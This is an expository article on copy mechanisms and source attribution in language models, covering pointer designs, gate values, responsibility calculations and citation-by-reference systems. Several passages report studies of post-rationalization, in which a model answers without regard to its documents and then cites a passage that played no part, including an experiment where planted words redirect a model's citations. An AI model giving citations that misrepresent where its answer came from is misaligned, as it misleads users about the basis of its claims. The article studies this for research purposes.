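# Copy Mechanisms and Source Attribution in Language Models

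## What it means to ask where a word came from

A copy mechanism is a component of a language model that predicts the next word by pointing to a place in the text where that word already appears. Source attribution is the attempt to trace a model's output back to its origin, which may be a document the user supplied or something the model learned in training. The two are related because some copy mechanisms compute a weight on copying for each word, and that weight might indicate where the word came from. Whether it does depends partly on how the mechanism works and partly on which of several things people mean when they ask where a word came from.

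### How a model arrives at a word

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token in a fixed vocabulary. This list of probabilities is called the next-token distribution. Software picks one token from the list, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of the tokens picked at each step. Because each token is picked in a separate step, one sentence can mix words from different sources.

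The distribution draws on two sources of information, the context and the model's parametric knowledge. The context is all the text the model can read: the user's question, any documents that come with it, and whatever the model has already written. Parametric knowledge is information learned during training and stored in the model's weights, the numbers that stay fixed while it runs. A model can produce this information even when it doesn't appear in the context.

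Attention connects the context to the prediction. At each position the network computes a score for every earlier position, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the vectors stored at those positions. Modern models do this many times in each of many layers. By the time the last layer produces probabilities, the contents of a document have usually blended into the network's internal state, which causes most of the difficulty with attribution.

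Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, report that about 60% of the tokens in FineWeb-Edu, a popular training corpus, already appear in the preceding 4,000 or so tokens. That figure is an upper limit on copying within that window, and the actual amount could be much lower. The word "the", for example, has an earlier occurrence on almost any page, but no model needs to copy it from there.

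### Paris, with and without a document

*Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its experiments with a model that is given a one-sentence document and then asked for the capital of France. If the document reads "The capital of France is Tokyo", and the instructions tell the model to prefer a relevant document to its own knowledge, the model answers "Tokyo". Nothing in its training favours that answer, so the document must be the source. If the document is about something else, such as the capital of Canada, the model answers "Paris", which appears nowhere in the context and so can only come from parametric knowledge.

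Now suppose the document reads "The capital of France is Paris". The model again answers "Paris", but it would have given that answer without the document too. We can't tell from the output whether the model copied the word, recalled it, or did some of both.

In ordinary use, a model's context and its training often supply the same answer. Engineers build retrieval systems, which search a collection for passages relevant to a question and place them in the context, so that the context will contain the right answer, and a large model has often learned that answer already. False documents are mainly an experimental tool. Researchers use them because a conflict between document and training makes the source of an answer visible, but Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) object in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* that such tests do not separate where an answer came from and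 which source wins when the two disagree. A method that does well on these tests may still not help when the context and training agree.

### Four questions in one

**Which branch supplied the probability?** Some models compute the next-token distribution as a weighted mixture of a copy distribution, which comes from pointing at positions in the context, and a vocabulary distribution, which comes from the ordinary output layer. Each of these routes is a branch, and the weight on the copy branch is the gate. Suppose "Paris" has a probability of 0.9, and that after weighting, the copy branch contributes 0.6 and the vocabulary branch 0.3. Then copying supplied two thirds of the probability. This answer is exact, but it exists only for models with two branches, and most models in use have only one branch.

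**Which position did the model point at?** A copy branch spreads its weight over positions, then adds up the weights of positions that hold the same token. If a document mentions Paris three times, the branch can give the word a high probability while splitting the weight among the three mentions. The position may also lie outside the document. If a model produces "Paris" from its training in its first sentence, it can copy the word from there into its second, since its own earlier output is part of the context. The pointer would then correctly identify the word's earlier position but would not show where the information came from.

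**Would the output change without the source?** One can test this by deleting the document, running the model again and checking whether "Paris" becomes less probable. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) measures the drop as the log-probability of the original response with the full context minus its log-probability without the source. With invented numbers again, if "Tokyo" has a probability of 0.95 with the false document and 0.0001 without it, the drop is about 9.2 (in natural logarithms). If "Paris" has a probability of 0.99 with the true document and 0.97 without it, the drop is about 0.02, and the document looks irrelevant.

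When two sources are each enough to produce the answer, removing one may change little because the model can still use the other. A passage that states the answer can therefore get a low removal score, and the score doesn't show whether a passage was useless or redundant. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, tested how much this matters. They fine-tuned models on a collection of cybersecurity texts to put its contents in the weights, then posed questions with six passages in the context, three from that collection and three from texts outside the fine-tuning data. They used four attribution methods to identify which passages the model already knew. The best result was 52% correct, where guessing gives 50%. None of the methods was designed to give such labels, so Trinh and colleagues added rules for turning scores into labels. These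 rules don't explain the poor results on the two smaller models, where results were also close to chance when they tried every possible cut-off on the raw scores.

**Does the source support the output?** Judging this requires only the document and the output. "The capital of France is Paris" supports "Paris" whether or not the model used it, and the sentence about Canada does not. A source can also support a false answer, as the Tokyo document supports "Tokyo."

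### Contributive and corroborative attribution

Two research communities had been using the word "attribution" for unrelated techniques. One taught models to produce citations, and the other traced a model's behaviour back to particular items in its training data. In *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) called the first corroborative attribution and the second contributive attribution.

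Corroborative attribution identifies sources that support an output. Formally, an evaluator takes a stretch of output z and a source s, and returns 1 if s corroborates z and 0 otherwise. Depending on how strictly corroboration is defined, z must appear verbatim in s, fairly paraphrase something in s, or only follow from s.

Contributive attribution identifies sources that influenced the output. Its evaluator returns a number between 0 and 1 for how important a source s was to a particular model M, compared with the same model trained without s. One variant checks whether the meaning of the output changes. Suppose a model gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres. A source contributed if a model trained without it would have answered "at least 3,000 kilometres", but not if that model would have answered "3,475,000 metres", which means the same thing. Worledge and colleagues wrote the definition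 for training data. In an appendix, they suggest a parallel for text in the prompt, based on what the model would have produced if the source had been missing from the context. Cohen-Wang and colleagues later built their method on that version.

Only the definition of contributive attribution includes the model M, so we can tell the two kinds of attribution apart by supposing that a different model produced the same sentence. Every corroborative attribution would still hold, because support is a relation between two texts, but contributive attributions would have to be worked out again for the new model.

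By this test, the support question is corroborative, and the removal question is contributive by definition. The questions about branch and position are harder to classify. They cannot be corroborative, because two models can print the same "Paris" through different branches. They are on the contributive side because they concern what happened inside a particular model, but neither is about a counterfactual. A vocabulary branch may favour "Paris" because attention retrieved the word from the document several layers earlier. A copy branch may point to "Paris" because the model had already learned the answer in training, and the document only supplied a position to point to. A gate value is therefore best treated as possible evidence for a contributive claim, and experiments are needed to determine how good that evidence is.

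A passage can influence an answer without supporting it, and the reverse also happens. If a model misreads a fact in a document and writes something false, a search for support may find nothing, while a contributive method should identify the passage the model misread. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give this example as a reason to prefer contribution. In the reverse case, a cited passage supports the answer but played no part in producing it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat and colleagues, 2024) studies this as post-rationalization, in which the model produces an answer without regard to the documents and then searches them for something to cite.

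Khan and Bhuyan (2026) show in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* that a model's citation can change while its answer and the passage that supports it stay the same. When asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, a small open model named Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. The researchers then pasted four words of that answer into a plot summary of an unrelated Batman cartoon and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the article was still in the context. Citations followed the planted words in 14.0%, 14.8% and 9.1% of cases on three question sets based on Wikipedia, and in 2.9% on a set drawn from the wider web. These rates measure how often planted words redirect a citation, not how many everyday citations are unfaithful.

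### Who needs the answer

In November 2022 a chatbot on Air Canada's website told a bereaved customer to apply for a reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the page it linked to ruled out requests made after travel. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal held the airline responsible for the chatbot's advice and ordered it to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars.

Brink and colleagues use the case to argue for contributive attribution. They say that knowing where the answer came from would have let the airline check it against official policy. It seems to me that the case shows a need for both kinds of attribution.

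Checking the chatbot's answer against the linked page would have caught the error, because the two contradicted each other, but it would not have shown the airline what to fix. A system that misreads the policy page needs a different fix from one that ignores the page and draws on something else. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of system its chatbot was.

Brink and colleagues also found that when the models they tested answered from the wrong source, error rates rose by up to 70%, though answering from the right source did not guarantee a correct answer. *Moffatt* was a small claim, but the stakes can be higher. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) names law and medicine as fields where a plausible citation that played no causal role in a wrong answer could lead people to trust it. Worledge and colleagues describe a lawyer who uses a model to draft a rental contract. The lawyer needs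 corroborative sources to confirm that the contract complies with local law, and contributive ones to find out whether a clause came from another state's contracts. Attribution is also useful for security. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use it to trace answers back to text that an attacker has inserted into the context, where the aim is to find what influenced the model and it hardly matters whether the text supports the answer.

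### From word caches to pointers

The idea of copying from recent text is older than neural language models. Goodman (2001), in *A Bit of Progress in Language Modeling*, observes that a speaker who uses a word is likely to use it again soon. Cache language models, which Kuhn introduced for speech recognition in 1988, therefore keep a tally of recent words and mix it with the predictions of a fixed model. Grave, Joulin and Usunier (2016), in *Improving Neural Language Models with a Continuous Cache*, note that "tiger" makes up 2.8% of the words on its own Wikipedia page and 0.0037% of Wikipedia as a whole, a ratio of more than 700. They gave their neural cache a fixed weight, but found that the best weight differed between a test set where the target word had usually appeared already and one where it seldom had. They suggested letting the weight depend on the context, which is what a gate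 does. Vinyals, Fortunato and Jaitly (2015), in *Pointer Networks*, developed pointing for a different purpose, to solve geometric puzzles such as finding the convex hull of a set of points, the smallest convex shape that encloses them all. The answer to such a puzzle is a list of input points, so the number of possible outputs changes with the input and a fixed vocabulary will not work. Earlier networks had used attention weights to blend the inputs together, but pointer networks treat the weights directly as a probability distribution over input positions. The same method copies text when the inputs are words. Pointer networks largely fell out of favour once self-attention, the form of attention described above, became standard, but Godey and Artzi have since brought the pointer back as a second output beside the ordinary one.

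## How a model mixes copying with generating

Write P_vocab for the vocabulary distribution, P_copy for the copy distribution and λ for the gate. P_copy(w) is the sum of the weights a_i on the positions i that hold the word w, and the weights on all positions add up to 1. The model's probability for w is then

P(w) = (1 − λ) · P_vocab(w) + λ · P_copy(w)

Most designs since 2016 fit this formula. They differ in how the model computes λ and the position weights, and those differences determine what an observer can read directly from the model as it writes.

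### Copying for rare words

The early designs dealt with words missing from a model's vocabulary, a problem that has since mostly disappeared. In 2016 most language models were recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and store what they have read in a fixed-size vector, the hidden state. Tasks such as summarization used two networks, an encoder to read the source and a decoder to write the output. The vocabulary held perhaps 30,000 or 50,000 whole words, and the placeholder UNK ("unknown") replaced all others. *Get To The Point* (See, Liu and Manning, 2017) gives an example from a news story about Muhammadu Buhari's election as president of Nigeria. The model without copying began a sentence with "UNK UNK says his administration is confident" because it could not output the name, even though the name was in the article. Modern vocabularies contain word pieces that can spell any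 name, so models no longer need a copy branch for this.

Attention alone was not enough for reliable copying, because it averages the vectors it retrieves. *Pointer Sentinel Mixture Models* (Merity, Xiong et al., 2016) gives the example of a model that attends equally to "January" and "March". The average of their vectors may be closest to "February", a word that isn't in the text. A pointer avoids this error because it selects a word from the text, in this case "January" or "March".

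Gu, Lu and colleagues (2016), in *Incorporating Copying Mechanism in Sequence-to-Sequence Learning*, built CopyNet, in which copying and generating compete inside a single softmax. A softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total. CopyNet's decoder gives each vocabulary word v a score u(v) and each source position j a score m_j. If Z is the total of all the exponentials, then

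P(w) = [exp u(w) + Σ exp m_j] / Z

where the sum runs over the positions that hold w. For a name outside the vocabulary the first term drops out, and the copy scores alone can still make the name probable.

CopyNet doesn't compute a gate, but anyone with the scores can calculate one, λ, by summing exp m_j over all source positions and dividing by Z. Godey and Artzi point out that this share grows with the number of positions. Suppose the vocabulary exponentials add up to 100 and each source position contributes 0.1. Then λ is 1/3 for a source of 500 words and 2/3 for a source of 2,000 words, even though no single word has become a better candidate. The individual positions are easier to interpret because each has its own score.

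CopyNet also has a way to copy several words in a row. After it copies a word, the decoder receives the encoder's vector for that position, which makes the next word in the source easier to pick. Gu and colleagues tested this on invented rewriting rules with slots for random strings of up to 15 symbols, and counted an answer as correct only if every symbol matched. When a rule required the string to appear twice, CopyNet was correct 98.3% of the time. A comparable network with attention but no copying was correct 22.3% of the time, and one without attention 1.5%.

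Merity and colleagues applied copying to plain language modelling, where there is no separate source and the model copies from a window of recent words. Their model turns its hidden state into a query vector and compares the query with a stored vector for each word in the window. It also compares the query with one extra learned vector, the sentinel. A softmax over all these comparisons produces weights that add up to 1, and any weight that falls on the sentinel goes to the vocabulary distribution. With g for the sentinel's weight,

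P(w) = g · P_vocab(w) + Σ a_i

where the sum again runs over the positions that hold w, and λ = 1 − g. In this formula the raw position weights add up to λ rather than to 1.

The gate is part of the pointer because a hidden state of fixed size can't reliably record which of several hundred words are still in the window. The pointer compares the query with the window directly, so the model doesn't need that record. The model reached a perplexity of 70.9 on the Penn Treebank, a standard test corpus, the best result at the time. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among, so lower is better.) An observer can read both the gate and the positions, but *May the Force Be with Your Copy Mechanism* (Choi, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) lists this design as having no explicit switch, presumably because g comes from the pointer's softmax rather than a separate calculation.

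See and colleagues gave the gate its own calculation. Their pointer-generator computes

λ = 1 − σ(w_h · h + w_d · d + w_x · x + b)

where h is the attention-weighted average of the source, d is the decoder's state, x is the vector for the last word written, and the other letters are learned. The function σ, called a sigmoid, squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The paper reports the quantity p_gen, which is 1 − λ. See and colleagues preferred this to CopyNet's shared softmax because a separate gate can raise or lower the probability of all copied words at once. It added 1,153 parameters to a network of 21.5 million.

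On a collection of news articles, copying raised the score for word overlap with human summaries from 31.33 to 36.44, and adding a mechanism to discourage repetition raised it to 39.53. Printing the first three sentences of each article scored higher, at 40.34. The design still spread widely, and in 2021 Choi and colleagues called it the de facto standard.

The pointer-generator uses the decoder's attention weights both as the copy distribution and to determine what the vocabulary branch reads from the source, whereas CopyNet computes attention and copy weights separately. When λ is close to 0 in the pointer-generator, a large weight on a source position shows that the decoder was reading there, even though it copied almost nothing from that position.

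### Copy-Paste Language Models

Godey and Artzi's design, from October 2026, adds a small copy branch to the end of an otherwise ordinary transformer. The layers below, which they call the backbone, read the context and produce a vector h_t at each position t. The copy branch and the generation branch both start from that vector.

The ordinary output layer scores every token in the vocabulary plus an extra copy token, which the model never outputs. The copy token's probability, c, is a first gate. Removing the copy token and rescaling the other probabilities to add up to 1 gives P_vocab.

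The copy branch multiplies h_t by one learned matrix to get a query, and multiplies the vector at each position so far by another to get a key. The score of a position is the dot product of the query and its key, divided by the square root of the number of dimensions in the key, as in self-attention. A softmax turns the scores into the position weights that make up P_copy.

The output layer may call for copying when nothing in the context is worth copying. The copy branch therefore has one more target, the sink, with a learned key of its own. If s is the share of the softmax that lands on the sink, that share goes back to the vocabulary distribution, and the effective gate is

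λ = c(1 − s)

Suppose c = 0.5 and s = 0.2, so that λ = 0.4. If "Paris" has a probability of 0.5 in the vocabulary distribution and 0.75 in the copy distribution, its final probability is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.6, with 0.3 coming from each distribution.

The sentinel of Merity and colleagues did both jobs with one number. Splitting the gate means that c is available before the model has looked at a single position, so software can sample in two stages. It first draws from the vocabulary plus the copy token. If it draws an ordinary token, it prints that token and skips the copy branch. If it draws the copy token, it computes the position weights and draws either a position, whose token it prints, or the sink, in which case it draws again from P_vocab. The chance of printing w is then

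(1 − c) · P_vocab(w) + c · [s · P_vocab(w) + (1 − s) · P_copy(w)]

which rearranges to the original mixture with λ = c(1 − s). Sampling this way is exact, and it leaves behind a record of which branch, and which position, each printed token was drawn from.

Software that always picks the most probable token can use a similar shortcut. Copying can add at most c to any token's probability. If the two highest vocabulary probabilities are p₁ and p₂, and (1 − c)(p₁ − p₂) is at least c, copying cannot make another token more probable than the leading one. With p₁ = 0.8, p₂ = 0.1 and c = 0.3, the left side is 0.49, which is more than c, so the software can ignore the copy branch for that token.

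Godey and Artzi trained models of 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens of web text, each alongside an ordinary model with the same backbone and settings. The copy branch adds about 0.5% to the parameters of the largest model and slows its training by about 3%. The 1.7-billion-parameter models reached the final loss of their ordinary counterparts 1.25 times faster, or twice as fast with a sliding-window backbone, where each layer attends only to the last 256 tokens.

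Scores on standard question sets improved modestly. The average for full-attention models rose from 62.45% to 63.06%. The largest gains were on a test in which the model must supply the last word of a passage, a word that often appears earlier in the passage. After fine-tuning on instructions, average scores for mathematics, coding and instruction-following rose by 1.2 to 5.1 points, depending on the backbone.

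The sliding-window models gained most, because the pointer can reach text that their attention can't. In one test, models had to recall a seven-digit number hidden in up to 64,000 tokens of filler. Averaged over all lengths and hiding places, the ordinary sliding-window model found the number 14.3% of the time and the Copy-Paste version 99.4%. Full attention improved only from 49.7% to 54.8%. Both full-attention models failed completely from 16,000 tokens on, because the backbone broke down on texts much longer than those it was trained on, and the pointer did not fix this.

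Godey and Artzi fine-tuned models to answer questions from a set of documents that only the copy branch could use. The backbone could not attend to the documents while it read the question or wrote the answer. With five irrelevant documents mixed in, the models kept 90% to 97% of the accuracy they had when the backbone could attend to the documents. With 500, they answered 34% to 38% of questions exactly, which equalled or beat every model that read the documents in the usual way. In an ordinary Copy-Paste model, information from a document can reach the answer through either branch. Restricting it to the copy branch makes the gate a much better guide to attribution.

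### How much the design matters

Godey and Artzi also rebuilt several rival designs on the same 135-million-parameter backbone, with the same data and kind of pointer. One of them, which Chang and colleagues proposed in 2023, uses a single softmax with no gate and scores tokens that already appear in the context with a separate formula. It averages the vectors of a token's earlier occurrences, so their individual positions are not readable.

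| Design | Can an observer read the gate? | Can an observer read positions? | Perplexity, full attention | Perplexity, 256-token window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No copying | No gate | No | 16.34 | 16.88 |
| Separate scoring for context tokens (Chang and colleagues) | No gate | No | 16.19 | 16.53 |
| Sigmoid gate (See and colleagues) | Yes | Yes, but the original shares them with attention | 15.94 | 16.20 |
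| Shared softmax (Gu and colleagues) | Only by calculation | Yes | 15.88 | 16.09 |
| Pointer sentinel (Merity and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Not in the comparison | Not in the comparison |
| Copy token with sink (Godey and Artzi) | Yes, as c and s | Yes | 15.85 | 16.02 |

Every tested pointer is clearly better than none, and the differences among them are small. Godey and Artzi describe those differences as within one or two standard deviations across training runs. That is about right for the shared softmax, but it seems to understate the sigmoid gate's deficit, which is 0.18 with the sliding window, where repeated runs varied by about 0.02. Without the sink, the copy token scored 15.87 and 16.10. In a further test, the sink made no difference once the window reached 512 tokens.

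Godey and Artzi say they chose the copy token and sink for convenience rather than performance. A developer interested in attribution can therefore pick the design that is easiest to inspect and lose almost nothing in quality.

A transformer's attention can already retrieve any earlier word, so it isn't obvious why a pointer should help. Godey and Artzi's explanation is that the pointer preserves more of the training signal. After each prediction, training sends corrections, called gradients, backwards through the network. The output layer produces one correction for each of the 49,152 tokens in the vocabulary, but the smallest model's backbone connects to that layer through a vector of only 576 numbers. Most of the signal does not fit, and over 99% of it, measured by size, was lost at the output layer. The copy branch has only one target per context position, and at early positions it preserved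 up to 85%.

They tested the explanation on an artificial language in which each sequence repeats one randomly chosen symbol. With a vocabulary of 512,000 symbols, an ordinary 135-million-parameter model predicted only 34% of symbols correctly, while the Copy-Paste model solved the task at every vocabulary size. They also trained models on single bytes, which need a vocabulary of only 257 entries. That fits easily into 576 numbers, so if the explanation is right, the copy branch should not help. It did not, with a loss of 0.6918 with the branch and 0.6908 without it. In a separate test on ordinary tokens, blocking the copy branch's corrections from reaching the backbone removed about three quarters of the gain.

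Copy-Paste models also predict better where the copy token has almost no probability, which makes sense if the main benefit is a better-trained backbone. I find the case for this explanation persuasive at the sizes tested, though nobody has yet trained a larger model this way. It is also a reason for caution about attribution, because a copy branch can improve training even if its gate doesn't accurately record where words come from.

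Copying can also be added to a model that is already trained. *CoCoLex* (2025) does this for legal text, to keep the output close to a source document. It stores the model's internal vectors for the words of the document and compares them with the current vector at each step. It then adds up the similarities for each word to get a copy distribution, and a confidence factor sets the balance between copying and generating. An add-on of this kind should not be expected to bring the gains that come from training with copying. When Godey and Artzi attached the neural cache of Grave and colleagues to their ordinary models, the best setting gave the cache a weight of 0.002 or less, which nearly switches it off.

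### Inserting text by reference

A mixture chooses each token separately, so it can't guarantee that a long copy will be exact. Models without a copy branch also have trouble copying exactly. In *When Copying Is Hard*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked three open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters to reproduce passages from contracts, scientific articles, code and strings of random characters. On average, the models got 51.9% exactly right, but they got under 14% of the contract clauses, which they had to place inside a structured format. Some errors were in the middle of a passage, such as a lowercase "p" for a capital in a random key. In others, the model kept generating text past the end of the passage. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the strongest model tested, got only 56% right on contracts.

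A learned pointer that copies whole spans, trained on top of the same frozen models, scored only 32.1%. Zhang and colleagues raised the average to 70.3% with a different system. When the recent output matches a stretch of the source, the system proposes the words that follow in the source and accepts them for as long as the model's own scores, with a small learned correction, favour the source. The accepted words always match the source, but the system can still start or stop copying in the wrong place.

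Software can enforce the match more strictly. *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a decoder that restricts the first token of a quotation to tokens found in the input. After that, the model may produce only the next token of the input or a closing quotation mark. The quotation has to be a continuous stretch of the input, though not necessarily the one the user wanted.

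In hard copying, the model writes a reference in place of the copied text, and ordinary software replaces the reference with the text it refers to. In *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references*, Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the statistics of a basketball game as a table of named fields and asked for a match report. Where the report needed the visiting team's city, the model wrote the field name "visitor.city" in double curly brackets, and a parser printed "Portland". A reader could hover over a number in the finished report to see which field it came from.

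A report can print the right number but take it from the wrong field, for example when two players have both scored 12 points. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues therefore checked by hand whether each reference in reports on 20 games fitted its sentence. The references were right 99.8% of the time with GPT-3.5 and 99.5% with GPT-4. Guessing the fields afterwards, by searching the finished text for matching values, was right in only 35% and 46% of cases.

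In up to 4% of the method's outputs, depending on the task and prompt, at least one reference pointed to nothing and appeared as "undefined". The text around the references could also be wrong. For example, a sentence could give the correct score but name the wrong winner. In a trial with 60 people, readers who could see the references checked reports 20% faster but were no better at finding errors.

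Liu (2026), in *Copy-as-Decode*, applies the idea to editing documents and code. The model writes a short program that amounts to "copy lines 12 to 40, then insert this new text", and software carries it out. When Liu supplied the correct programs, the software reproduced all 482 edited documents. But the method depends on picking the right lines, and shifting the line numbers at random by at most one left only 15.5% of the documents correct. A small model trained to write such programs repaired 12% to 17% of faulty Python functions exactly.

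Commercial systems use a milder form. Anthropic's *Citations*, the documentation for a Claude feature, explains that software divides documents into sentences or other blocks. The model then marks its citations in a standard format, and software turns them into quoted text and a location. Anthropic says this guarantees that each citation contains a valid pointer to the documents. The guarantee covers only the quotation, since the model still writes the claim beside it in the ordinary way.

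Hard copying establishes where the inserted text came from more firmly than any gate does. If someone changes a player's points from 30 to 31 in the table, the same reference will produce 31, whatever the model learned in training. But the model still chooses the reference, so post-rationalization is still possible. Khan and Bhuyan's planted words influenced this choice, and a valid pointer does not protect against them.

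## What a gate value says about a single token

A model with a copy branch computes the gate before it has a next token, so the gate's value depends only on the text so far. If the model prints "Paris" at a step where the gate was 0.7, the gate would also have been 0.7 had the next token been "Lyon" or "the". The 0.7 alone therefore doesn't show that the model probably copied "Paris".

To learn anything about "Paris", we also need the probability that each branch gave to that word. Say the copy distribution gave it 0.1 and the vocabulary distribution 0.6. Copying then contributed 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 and the vocabulary branch 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. The total is 0.25, and copying supplied 0.07/0.25 = 0.28 of it. This share is the responsibility of the copy branch for the word w:

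r = λ · P_copy(w) / P(w)

So even with a gate of 0.7, the vocabulary branch supplied 72% of the probability of "Paris".

### Gate and responsibility

The distinction between prior and posterior gate values comes from work on combining several small networks into one. In *Hierarchical Mixtures of Experts and the EM Algorithm*, Jordan and Jacobs (1993) used a gating network to decide how much weight each "expert" network should get for a given input. They called the gate values prior probabilities because the gating network computes them before the output is known. Given the output, Bayes' rule turns them into posterior probabilities, which are the chances that each expert produced it. Jordan and Jacobs used the correct answer to a training example as the output, but the same formula applies to a token that a language model has just generated.

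*Deep Latent-Variable Models for Text Generation* (Shen, 2022) applies this reasoning to the pointer-generator. It treats the branch and the copied position as hidden variables and defines the "pointing ratio" as the responsibility averaged over the words of a text.

Bayes' rule is easiest to follow in terms of odds:

r / (1 − r) = [λ / (1 − λ)] × [P_copy(w) / P_vocab(w)]

In the example, the gate value sets the odds of copying at 7 to 3. But "Paris" is six times as probable in the vocabulary distribution as in the copy distribution, so the odds that it was copied fall to 7 to 18. The responsibility is higher than the gate value only when the copy distribution gives the word more probability than the vocabulary distribution does.

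The gate is still correct as an average. All the tokens other than "Paris" have a combined probability of 0.75, and copying supplies 0.63 of that, so copying's responsibility for them is 0.84. Weighting the two responsibilities by the probability of each outcome gives 0.25 × 0.28 + 0.75 × 0.84 = 0.7, which equals the gate. This holds for any mixture. In a long text sampled from P, the average gate is therefore a good estimate of how much the model copied, even though the gate at a single step can be far from copying's responsibility for the token printed there.

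Names often take several tokens, and each token has its own responsibility, r. Suppose a Copy-Paste model generates a name in two tokens, with r = 0.9 for the first and r = 0.4 for the second. The second step depends on the first token but not on the branch that supplied it, so the probabilities multiply. The chance that copying supplied both tokens is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, and the chance that it supplied at least one is 1 − 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.94. Someone who says the model copied a name needs to specify which they mean.

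### One output, many possible gates

Responsibility is only as informative as the gate and the two distributions used to compute it, which the model's output does not determine. Suppose the next-token distribution is "Paris" 0.5, "Lyon" 0.2 and "the" 0.3, and only "Paris" and "Lyon" appear in the context. A model could produce this distribution without copying, by setting λ = 0 and putting all three probabilities in P_vocab. It could also produce it by setting λ = 0.7, copying "Paris" and "Lyon" in the proportion 5 to 2, and using the vocabulary branch only for "the". The responsibility for "Paris" would be 0 in the first case and 1 in the second.

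Fixing the copy distribution narrows the range of possible gate values but still doesn't determine a single one. If "Lyon" has a total probability of 0.2 and P_copy gives one half each to "Paris" and "Lyon", the gate can be anything from 0 to 0.4. Above 0.4, copying alone would give "Lyon" a probability of more than 0.2.

| Gate λ | P_copy (Paris, Lyon) | P_vocab (Paris, Lyon, "the") | r for "Paris" | r for "Lyon" |
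|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any | 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.125, 0.375 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.714, 0.286 | 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |

The general limit comes from solving the mixture formula for the vocabulary distribution:

P_vocab(v) = [P(v) − λ · P_copy(v)] / (1 − λ)

No probability can be negative, so λ · P_copy(v) can't exceed P(v) for any token. The gate can therefore take any value up to the minimum of P(v)/P_copy(v) over all tokens the copy distribution can produce.

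Statisticians call this problem mixture proportion estimation. *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility* (Zhu, Fjeldsted and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from radiation detection. A detector records gamma rays from a known source, such as caesium-137, together with background radiation. The investigator knows the source's energies but not those of the background, which usually covers a wider range, so any part of the apparent source signal could be background at the same energies. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013) explains more generally that nobody can decide which decomposition is correct without direct knowledge of the second component. The data do determine the largest possible share of the known component, which is the minimum ratio above.

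The true share equals that maximum if the known component covers something that the other component cannot produce. In a language model, this would mean that the pointer puts weight on a token whose probability in the vocabulary distribution is exactly zero. A softmax gives every token in the vocabulary at least a tiny probability, so for ordinary tokens this never quite happens, and any gate below 1 is lower than the limit. A formula in Zhu and colleagues shows by how much. Applied to a gate, it gives

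limit = λ + (1 − λ) · min [P_vocab(v) / P_copy(v)]

In the second row of the table, the smallest ratio is 0.125/0.5 = 0.25, for "Lyon", and 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4.

Anyone with access to the model can read λ and both distributions directly, without estimating the gate from the output, so responsibility can be computed exactly. But standard training scores a model only on the final mixture, P, and any two rows of the table would get the same score. If training produces a gate of 0.4 rather than 0, the cause must be something other than the accuracy of the prediction at that step, such as the design of the network or the path that training took.

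A real network has less freedom than the table suggests. The same weights must produce the gate and both distributions at every position in every text, so the decomposition can't vary freely from token to token. Godey and Artzi's models trained on single bytes provide some evidence of how much freedom remains. Adding the copy branch left their loss almost unchanged, although the average gate rose from effectively 0 to 0.11. A version without the sink had an average gate of 0.18, and its loss was also within 0.002 of the ordinary model's. The amount of copying therefore ranged from none to almost a fifth with hardly any effect on prediction, though these are averages from separately trained models and don't show two decompositions of exactly the same distribution.

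### When the branch is certain

For some tokens the gate's value doesn't matter, because only one branch could have produced them. In an example from See and colleagues, the summary of a tennis report begins "andy murray defeated dominic thiem". The surname "thiem" was not in the model's vocabulary, so P_vocab gave it zero probability and r = 1. The word "defeated" appears nowhere in the article, so P_copy gave it zero probability and r = 0. The word "dominic" was in both the vocabulary and the article, so we would need the actual probabilities to compute r.

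A word outside the vocabulary also determines the gate value at that step. Since r = 1 for such a word, the responsibility formula gives a single value, λ = P(w)/P_copy(w). Zhu and colleagues describe this exception, in which one component can produce something that the other can't.

Modern word-piece vocabularies have removed most of these cases. "Thiem" might become "th" and "iem", and the vocabulary branch gives each piece some probability, so r can be very close to 1 but not equal to it. The vocabulary branch may also become more useful partway through a name, because the first piece narrows what can follow.

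Word pieces also make the copy branch less necessary, so we have less reason to assume that a rare name came through it. See and colleagues added a pointer to a model that used whole words, and its word overlap with human summaries rose by about five points. Shen repeated the comparison on the same collection of news articles with a vocabulary of word pieces, and the score rose only from 39.79 to 40.03. On two other collections, the pointer changed the score by 0.13 and −0.03. Shen concluded that the model without a pointer had learned most of the copying by itself. The two experiments also differed in other ways, including how they prevented repetition, but the difference in the pointer's benefit is large.

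A pointer that copies exact tokens cannot have supplied a token that is absent from the context. If about 60% of tokens in ordinary web text have already appeared in the preceding few thousand tokens, this rules out copying for the other 40%. That share shrinks as the context grows and as tokens get smaller. For a model that works on single bytes, nearly every byte has already occurred in the context, so the test is almost useless.

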